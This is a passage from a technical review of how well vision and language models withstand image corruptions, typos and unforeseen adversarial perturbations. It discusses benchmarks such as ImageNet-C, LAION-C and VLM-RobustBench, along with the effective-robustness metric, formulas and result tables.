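| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise by 24.6 points but lowered it on the contrast corruption by 25.3 points. Average accuracy over all 15 corruptions still rose from 77.3% to 82.9%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop on contrast. Similarly, on ImageNet, average accuracy over 12 corruptions rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, while accuracy on fog fell from 57.2% to 47.4%.

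A more direct test supports the explanation. Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed total size, limited to one band of frequencies. With noise in the lowest band, the network trained on clean pictures had less than half the error rate of the networks trained on Gaussian noise or on adversarial perturbations. With high-frequency noise, those two networks did far better than the clean-trained one.

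These results also show roughly how much the scores on different families duplicate each other. Across the six networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison, the correlation between accuracy on shot noise and accuracy on speckle noise is 0.99, and the correlation between fog and contrast is 0.81. For shot noise and fog it is -0.63, so networks that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Six networks are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, especially as two of them had filters that removed high or low frequencies. Still, testing on both shot and speckle noise gives little more information than testing on either one. The overlapping score, a later tool for choosing suites, measures this kind of duplication between two corruptions.

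Frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise with the same average energy as fog at every frequency. This training lowered the network's accuracy from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest, though it should have raised accuracy if frequency were all that mattered. The researchers suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies contain most of the picture. A developer can therefore use the frequency account to anticipate some of the harm from training on static, but not to design training that protects against fog.

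### Measuring how close training noise comes to test noise

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked more generally whether similarity between the training augmentations and the test noise predicts the error. In their opening example, the test noise is motion blur. Researchers usually remove the test corruptions from their augmentations, but a program with no blur function can still produce something very like motion blur by overlaying several shifted copies of a picture. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with such geometric changes did much better on motion blur than a network trained without them, while colour changes gave no gain.

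To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues take a network trained with only the default augmentation and read the numbers in its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, for a picture $x$. They then describe a transformation $t$, such as one particular blur, by how far it moves those numbers on average over a fixed sample of pictures $\mathbb{D}_S$:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathbb{D}_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

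Two transformations are similar if their values of $f$ are close, even if their program code has nothing in common. Training schemes usually produce many different transformations, so the next step is to compare a whole scheme $p_a$ with a corruption $p_c$. The minimal sample distance draws a large set $\mathbb{A}$ of transformations from the scheme and finds the one that comes closest to the corruption's average position:

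$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}\sim p_a}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

An invented example shows why the formula takes the minimum. Suppose $f$ has two coordinates, a blur sits at (3, 0), and a scheme produces transformations at (0, 5), (-4, 1) and (2.5, 0.5). The transformations' average position is about 4.1 from the blur, but the nearest transformation is only 0.7 away. If a network needs only occasional examples of something blur-like, the smaller distance should be the better predictor.

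Networks seem to need only occasional examples of a type of noise during training. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. The distance between the averages grew steadily as that share fell, so it was a misleading predictor of error.

For the main experiment, they took nine simple transformations, five geometric and four of colour, and used each of the $2^9=512$ possible subsets as a training scheme. They trained a network with each scheme and compared its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C with the scheme's distance from each corruption, which they estimated from 100,000 sampled transformations. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means that both put the schemes in the same order. It reached 0.90 for impulse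 noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The three exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27), so a small distance is only weak evidence of low error on those.

A correlation over 512 schemes could partly reflect some other property of the transformations, but Mintun and colleagues also varied the similarity directly, using AugMix. AugMix blends several randomly chosen chains of simple transformations into one picture. They sampled 100,000 AugMix transformations, sorted them by distance from the test corruptions and trained on only part of the list. Training on the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about 5 points compared with ordinary AugMix, while training on the nearest raised it by only about 1. Random AugMix already contains enough similar examples, and about 1,000 fixed random transformations worked as well as an unlimited supply.

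### Ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C

If similarity to the test noise explains part of a method's success, the method should do worse on dissimilar noise. To check this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"). They started with 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online, and made ten severities of each, keeping the images recognizable to people.

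The corruptions most distant from ImageNet-C would probably also have been the most destructive, so the researchers considered only sets of ten on which an ordinarily trained network's average error was within 1 percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. They sampled 100,000 such sets and measured each set's distance from ImageNet-C by averaging the distance from each of its corruptions to the nearest one in ImageNet-C. The ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance became the new benchmark, which includes plasma noise, checkerboards, concentric waves, sparkles and the distortion of light passing through water. The researchers fixed this procedure before looking at any results for the training methods.

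The table gives average error in per cent for ResNet-50 networks. The last two columns give the improvement over ordinary training, in percentage points.

| Training method | ImageNet-C error | New-set error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
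| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to random square patches, kept only an eighth of its gain. DeepAugment, which distorts a picture's internal representation in a network, kept a little over half when combined with AugMix. Stylized-ImageNet repaints the textures of training pictures. Adversarial noise training, a method by Rusak and colleagues, trains a second network to produce the noise that most confuses the classifier.

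The ranking of the methods also changed. Patch Gaussian beat AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lost to it by 0.9 on the new set. All seven methods still beat ordinary training there, though, and the best method on ImageNet-C was again the best.

Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from their architecture, training procedure or amount of data, rather than from augmentation, to check whether the new corruptions are simply harder for any good network.

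| Control model | ImageNet-C error | New-set error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, trained on about a billion images | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 |

Three of the five did better on the new set, one did equally well on both, and one lost 1.1 points. The augmented networks' losses of 0.7 to 7.3 points therefore probably come from the mismatch between their training and the new noise.

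The size of the loss still depends heavily on which corruptions are in the set. Every method greatly reduced the error on blue noise, a pattern of scattered dark pixels that resembles impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues suspect that their distance measure overstated the difference between blue noise and impulse noise. Without blue noise and checkerboards, the error is 57.4% with ordinary training, 57.3% with AutoAugment, 57.2% with Patch Gaussian and 54.3% with AugMix, so AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian bring almost no gain and AugMix brings about 3 points. The strongest method, DeepAugment with AugMix, lowered the error by 31 points on single-frequency waves but by only about 2 on inverse sparkles.

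The new set was also chosen to be far from the old one. New noise in a real camera may be closer to something in ImageNet-C, in which case more of the gain should carry over. The table is therefore a better guide to how badly carry-over can fail than to how much of the gain is usually lost.

### Attacks that the developer did not foresee

In the experiments so far, the noise left out of training was generated at random. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, asked the same question about worst-case robustness. They turned fog, snow, JPEG compression and a striped pattern called Gabor noise into attacks. An ordinary fog program generates a random fog pattern, whereas the attack uses the model's gradients to search for the pattern most likely to make the model misclassify the image.

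To compare attacks of different strength, they score a model $M$ against an attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

$\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy reached by training against that attack. A score of 100 therefore means the model does as well as the best models trained against the attack. The overall score, mUAR, averages UAR over six attacks that developers should keep out of training: the four new ones, image warping and $\ell_1$ changes.

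Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks was the most common defence at the time. The table shows Kang and colleagues' results as they raised the largest change allowed per pixel, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Largest pixel change in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
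| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a change of 4, the scores on the familiar and unfamiliar attacks rise together, so the first is a fair guide to the second. Between 8 and 16, the score on the familiar attack rises by 6.5 while the score on the unfamiliar attacks falls by 4.7. A developer who tested only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have chosen the model at 16, even though it does worse on the unfamiliar attacks than the model at 8.

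Training against $\ell_2$ attacks did better, scoring 50.7 on the unforeseen attacks. Adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to the training doubled the computation required and raised the score only to 50.9. AugMix, which uses no attacks, raised the score of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against strong image warping, which generally improved accuracy under strong warping but lowered it under all four other types of attack.

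A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) expanded the benchmark to 19 attacks. Eight form the main test, and the other eleven are available for tuning. A model's score is its unweighted average accuracy under the eight. A ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 38.9% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack but 10.0% under the eight. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network without adversarial training, had 0.0% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 19.2% under the eight. Ranking these two models by accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack therefore gives the wrong order for the eight unfamiliar attacks.

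A model that is robust to attacks is not necessarily robust to ordinary noise either. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and its ImageNet-C accuracy was 29.1%, ten points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50. The training lowered accuracy most on fog and contrast, the two low-frequency corruptions on which Gaussian noise training also did badly.

### Generated pictures: ImageNet-D

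*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) moved further from the usual corruptions. It used Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to show familiar objects against unusual backgrounds or with unusual textures and materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, recognised about 95% of the objects before the pictures were filtered. The final set contains the 4,835 pictures that four chosen models all got wrong and in which people confirmed the object was still recognisable.

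Methods that help on ImageNet-C did not help on ImageNet-D, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 10.2%. DeepAugment lowered the ImageNet-C error score (mCE) from 81.7 to 70.3, but its ImageNet-D accuracy was 9.4%. AugMix and Stylized-ImageNet each scored 8.8% on ImageNet-D, and adversarial noise training scored 10.1%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C does not accurately represent real robustness in their setting. Their result is weaker evidence about noise than this suggests, because a strange background or material does not damage the picture, so there was no strong reason to expect any of the methods to help. The way the group selected the pictures also put all the scores near the bottom of the scale, and differences of about a point may mean little. However, the selection does not obviously favour ordinary training, since one of the four models used to pick the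 failures was a ResNet-50.

In one experiment, training on generated pictures improved accuracy on similar pictures and, to a lesser extent, on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues further trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on generated pictures that the chosen models had classified correctly. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%, but only to 10.4% when the extra pictures came from ImageNet. On the real photographs in ObjectNet, its accuracy rose from 21.5% to 26.1% with the generated pictures and to 24.8% with the extra ImageNet pictures.

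### Held-out noise is still designed noise

A single failure on a reasonable type of noise left out of training is enough to refute a broad claim of robustness. But experiments with such noise are a poor way to estimate how often a model will fail in use, because the omitted types are as hand-picked as those in any other test suite.

Mintun and colleagues liken augmentations to the training data in ordinary machine learning, and corruptions to the test data. By this analogy, developers need a separate set of corruptions for tuning that differ from the test corruptions. ImageNet-C's four spare types are a poor choice because they closely resemble the test types. For models trained on web images, it is hard to know which distortions were held out of training, so LAION-C, a later benchmark, uses distortions that are unlikely to occur in such images.

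These experiments don't settle whether gains on synthetic noise carry over to real noise. Mintun and colleagues expect them to carry over where the real noise is similar, by their measure, to something in training, but often not elsewhere. They suggest looking for synthetic corruptions as close as possible to recorded noise, but their own experiments include no recordings.

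## Tests of models trained on web-scale data

Researchers can hold a type of noise out of training only if they know what the training set contains. They could be fairly confident of that with ImageNet, but newer vision models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures scraped from the web with little filtering, many of them already blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model can handle unfamiliar noise, or only that it was trained on the same noise.

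In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C can no longer distinguish these two cases. They searched LAION, a public collection of web images that many models train on, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related words. They easily found pictures resembling all four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital damage).

Finding such pictures doesn't show how much they contribute to the scores. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed pictures from CLIP's training data if they were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's pictures are. Models trained on the remaining data lost little accuracy and still generalized far better than comparable models trained on ImageNet, so close matches in the training data can't be the whole explanation. But Li and colleagues cite this work for changes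 in picture style, which leaves the question open for blur and static. They did not run a direct test, which would involve removing noisy pictures from a web-scale training set, retraining the model and scoring it on ImageNet-C.

### Six distortions meant to be new

They instead designed distortions so artificial that even web-scale collections should contain few examples.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture |
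|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile of a grid with another picture of similar colour |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture as short, bent line segments |
| Glitched | shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels |
| Luminance checkerboard | lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars |
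| Stickers | covers the picture with up to 1,200 small patches of other pictures |

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on about 131,000 images. They made the images by applying each distortion, at five strengths, to 273 ImageNet pictures from each of 16 broad categories.

Besides the search, they give two numerical arguments that these distortions are newer to the models than those in ImageNet-C. One is difficulty: on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C the models' scores level off near the top, while on LAION-C they still vary widely. The other is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the features a network computes from them. If the features have means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, then

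$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With features from a CLIP-trained network, the distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

Difficulty is weak evidence of novelty, because a distortion can also be hard simply because it destroys information. At full strength, for example, the stickers hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues also picked distortions that challenged current models and set the top strength so that either people or one of the models would do no better than chance.

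The FID doesn't depend on accuracy, but it compares whole collections. A collection of several hundred million pictures could include thousands of photo mosaics and pieces of glitch art without noticeably changing its mean or covariance. Those could matter, since Mintun and colleagues found that a network needs only occasional examples of a type of noise during training to become more robust to it. The distance of 70 shows that LAION-C pictures are unusual for the web, but not that the models have never seen anything like them.

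Li and colleagues also ran an experiment to check that the task was solvable, and it is arguably better evidence. They took a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION pictures and trained it further on 336,000 pictures with the six distortions. If the model had already learned to handle a distortion, the extra training should have helped little. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after this training, alongside that of the best person and the best of the 18 models with a published breakdown.

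| Distortion | Before extra training (%) | After extra training (%) | Best person (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

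Extra training added 25 to 43 points on five of the distortions, so much of the original loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with them rather than from missing information. It added less than 10 points on the checkerboard, which was apparently not very new to this model. Li and colleagues do not report the same experiment on ImageNet-C, which would have been a useful comparison.

### Comparing models with people

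Nineteen students classified the distorted pictures in 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. Each student saw two of the six distortions, so only about six people were tested on each. The best human scores on each distortion averaged 55.2%. Two large vision transformers from the EVA family scored 67.5% and 66.8%, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 54.1%, and a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. In 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people had beaten the standard networks on most distortions.

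The best models' lead comes from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers, where they beat the best person by 18 to 41 points. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model are within five points of each other. Li and colleagues suspect that models classify heavily covered pictures partly from the bits of background still visible. That works when boats appear on water but would help less with familiar objects in unusual places.

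Training methods may also have prepared some models for certain distortions. Developers train EVA models partly by hiding pieces of a picture and having the network predict what is missing, which resembles recognizing an object partly covered by stickers. BEiT-v2-L, another model trained this way, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes, where guessing would give 6.25%. A CLIP-based vision transformer of similar size scored 22.4% on stickers and 55.4% on shapes. Both distortions hide most of the object behind clutter, so a tester might easily have used one to predict results on the other and ranked these two models in the wrong order.

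### Do such strange distortions say anything about deployment?

An obvious objection to LAION-C is that any distortion strange enough to be new to a web-trained model is too strange to occur in use. For example, one of its distortions turns a photograph into a mosaic of other photographs, which no ordinary camera does.

A buyer whose cameras produce blur and static wants a model that handles them, whether or not it learned to do so from similar training images, so ImageNet-C is still informative for that buyer. Training on similar images becomes a problem only when someone treats the score as evidence about noise that is missing from both the test suite and the training data.

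LAION-C addresses that second use, but it samples only a small and extreme part of the possible new noise. Because Li and colleagues tuned the strengths to cover the full range of difficulty, the accuracies don't show how often a model would fail in practice. The ranking of models is more useful. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the two benchmarks was 0.66, which means that, if there are no ties, they rank 83% of pairs of models in the same order. Accuracy on ImageNet-C thus predicts a good deal about performance even on very odd distortions, although some of the agreement may reflect general model quality. Li and colleagues did not compare either benchmark with recorded noise, so it is unknown whether LAION-C predicts performance on real, unfamiliar noise any better than ImageNet-C does.

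### What a suite of noise and compression would miss

In VLM-RobustBench, released in March 2026, Saxena and colleagues tested a wide range of mostly ordinary image changes and did not try to find ones missing from the training data. Of the 49 types of change, 42 have three strengths and seven, such as mirroring the picture, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. They tested 11 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. Nine of the models answer directly and supply the main results, while two "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL write out their reasoning first.

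The 8-point loss from mild glass blur on MMBench is small compared with the losses from upsampling and from elastic distortion, which stretches the picture unevenly. The table gives the average loss in percentage points at the strongest setting.

| Change | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
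| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |

Suppose a developer had tested these models only on noise and JPEG compression. The strongest compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point, and the largest loss from any noise was about 14 points. Upsampling lowered one Molmo2 model's score by 33.9 points, so the developer would have underestimated the worst loss by more than half. Molmo2 would also have looked about as robust as Qwen3-VL and more than twice as robust as Gemma 3, although it lost more points than either of them under upsampling.

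The narrow suite would also have missed the damage from two simple changes. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. Part of this loss may be legitimate, because these changes can alter the right answer. For example, turning a picture upside down can change which object is on top, and inverting its colours can change the answer to a question about colour.

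Saxena and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because the models cut each picture into small patches. Warping or resampling changes the structure within and between patches, while noise and darkening leave most of it in place. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for why mild glass blur did more harm than strong glass blur in all four families. A reversal that regular is unlikely to be chance, but the cause could be either the models or the program that generates the blur.

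The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of noise. On MMBench, removing the picture lowers accuracy by 46.7 points on average. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, university-level questions, it lowers accuracy by only 11.9 points, because models can answer many of the questions from the text. Damaging the pictures therefore seems to do less harm on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B even scored slightly better on average with damaged pictures than with clean ones, which shows that it was making little use of them.

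Reasoning did not make up for the visual information lost under strong upsampling. On clean MMMU-Pro images, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% and the direct version 35.2%. With strong upsampling, the scores fell to 26.9% and 26.3%, which reduced the thinking version's lead from 14.8 points to 0.6.

Results for larger models tested later in 2026 also depend on the details of the test. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a large model with an added vision component, on MMMU-Pro pictures with Gaussian noise. Noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.10 had no statistically detectable effect, so testing only up to that level would have suggested that the model was robust to noise. However, in a further test with wider margins of error, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 lowered accuracy by 5.6 points (95% interval: 0.6 to 10.6).

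*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that accept text, pictures and sound, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Strong visual noise lowered the scores of the six proprietary models by 11.6 points on average and those of the eight open models by 11.3. The proprietary models were more robust than the open ones mainly to perturbations that did little harm, so a test suite of mild perturbations would have overstated their advantage.

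### Typing errors and letter case

Misspelled text is as common on the web as blurred pictures, so language models may also have been trained on the kinds of noise used to test them. Tests with typing errors show large differences in robustness between models, though all were presumably trained on text containing such errors.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* tested 41 models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to sort short requests to a voice assistant into 60 intents, such as setting an alarm. Among the 28 models with usable accuracy on clean requests, typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

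Lowercasing caused a loss of exactly 0.0 for all 28 models, whereas even removing punctuation moved some scores by more than a point. The most likely explanation is that the requests were already in lower case, in which case the result doesn't show that lowercasing is harmless. The paper gives no information on this. Testers can check for this problem by counting how many inputs each perturbation alters.

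A small loss to typos also doesn't make a model the better choice. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 71.8% on clean requests and lost 11.7 points to typos, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.4% and lost 1.3. With typos, they scored 60.1% and 61.1%, a difference of five requests out of 500. If a share $t$ of the requests in use contains typos like these, the expected accuracies are $71.8-11.7t$ and $62.4-1.3t$. These are equal at $t\approx0.90$, so Qwen2-7B-Instruct is the better choice unless more than about 90% of requests contain such typos.

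*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) compared three kinds of letter error (wrong, doubled and missing letters) on 12 open models with up to about 14 billion parameters. The results carried over fairly well from one kind of error to another. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning over stories, Microsoft's Phi-4 lost the most under all three (9.8, 6.9 and 7.3 points). The results carried over less well from one test to another. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell steadily as the share of misspelled words rose, but on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, two small Gemma models scored higher with typos than without.

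Kodavali and Singh suggest that the Phi models are fragile because their developers relied on synthetic and carefully filtered text, which contains few misspellings. If so, other models are robust to noisy text because they were trained on it. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the models also differ in many other ways.

In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models from these changes, but much less when the tester padded the prompt with extra text. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), errors in the letters within Korean syllables did more harm than missing spaces, including in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

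*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with keyboard errors at a rate of 10%. The standard and thinking modes had nearly the same accuracy on clean text, but the thinking mode lost 14.7 points on average, the most of any frontier configuration in the study. Accuracy fell most on school mathematics problems and least on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage from typos. The exact loss is uncertain because the sample size was only 100, but the result is no evidence that reasoning helps a model handle bad input.

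### Whether different errors disrupt the same parts of a network

If typos and shuffled words disrupted the same parts of a language model, testing it with one could teach us something about how it handles the other. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such overlap in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They applied six types of perturbation to 300 Wikipedia passages and ran the passages through four sizes of the 2019 model GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models.

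They measured the effect on output in two ways. Output divergence is the share of the generated text that changes, from 0 to 1. The negative log-likelihood measures how poorly the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word):

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 30%.

| Perturbation | Output divergence | NLL |
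|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Which perturbation is worst depends on which of the two measures is used. Random characters change the generated text most, while random tokens harm prediction most. Adding more noise doesn't always raise the NLL either. Increasing the rate of random characters from 30% to 50% lowered it to 6.73. Some errors are also much more harmful than the average random error. When Chan and colleagues used gradients to pick harmful replacement tokens, GPT-2's NLL at the 30% rate was 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens in the same positions.

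The study examined GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the components that control how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. Some heads help the model continue a sequence that has appeared before. Under all six types of perturbation, the more strongly a head had this function, the more its attention tended to spread out, with correlations from 0.27 for random characters to 0.61 for shuffling. Heads that mainly attend to the previous token showed the opposite tendency under all six types. The perturbations thus affect similar kinds of heads, though to different degrees.

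Chan and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the network's internal activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. At high noise rates, random characters and typos lowered the estimated dimension in the early layers, while random tokens raised it.

Chan and colleagues used activation patching to find which heads cause the errors in the output, which neither kind of measurement shows. They ran the model on damaged text, replaced one head's output with its output on the clean text, and measured how much of the original prediction quality returned. Patching heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to restored the most quality, both for random tokens (a correlation of 0.74) and for shuffling (0.60). The association remained after the researchers accounted for each head's layer and overall strength, but copying itself may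 not be the cause. Patching also requires the clean and damaged texts to line up token by token. Typos often change the number of tokens in a word, so the researchers could not use patching to test whether typos act through the same heads.

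## Synthetic and natural test scores compared across many models

Experiments with held-out corruptions only compare synthetic corruptions with each other. To learn whether synthetic scores predict performance on real photographs, researchers can test many models on both synthetic and natural shifts and measure how closely the two sets of scores correlate. If the models that do best on synthetic corruptions also do best on real photographs taken under new conditions, the synthetic tests are useful for choosing a model.

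Three groups compared synthetic and natural test scores across many models and reached conflicting conclusions. Taori and colleagues (2020) found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak guide to robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, concluded that ImageNet-C scores track robustness to real-world corruptions, and Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for street scenes. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the natural shifts they used and in whether they corrected for clean accuracy.

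### Effective robustness

Good models tend to do well on everything, so raw scores on any two tests usually correlate. A strong network makes fewer mistakes than a weak one on images with simulated fog and on newly collected photographs, even if the two tasks have nothing else in common.

Taori and colleagues give an example with two models, here called P and Q. P scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one. Q scores 90% and 76%. Q is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but they regard P as more robust because it lost only 5 points, while Q lost 14.

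To make this precise, they ask how well an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy would do on the shifted data. If $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one, its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the expected shifted accuracy of a model with clean accuracy $x$. Taori and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from standard models, meaning models that developers trained on ImageNet alone with no method for improving robustness. They first convert every accuracy to the logit scale, $\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, because the relationship is closest to a straight line there. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. They then fit

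$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x))=w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b$$

Suppose the fit gave $w=1$ and $b=-0.6$ (invented values). An ordinary model with 80% clean accuracy would then score 68.7% on the shifted data, and one with 90% would score 83.2%. P's effective robustness is 75 − 68.7 = 6.3 points, and Q's is 76 − 83.2 = −7.2 points.

Someone who only wants the highest accuracy on the shifted data should still choose Q. Effective robustness is more useful for judging a training method, because it separates gains in robustness from gains in general accuracy. But a method can raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes a given model's accuracy on the shifted data.

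### Results for 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions, most of which were corruptions at various severities. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with some method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet training set.

One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected to reproduce the ImageNet test set. Every standard model lost accuracy on it, and clean accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding. For the nonstandard models, Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with robustness to synthetic shifts. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

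Four models from their results show that a model can improve on one kind of shift without improving on the other. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
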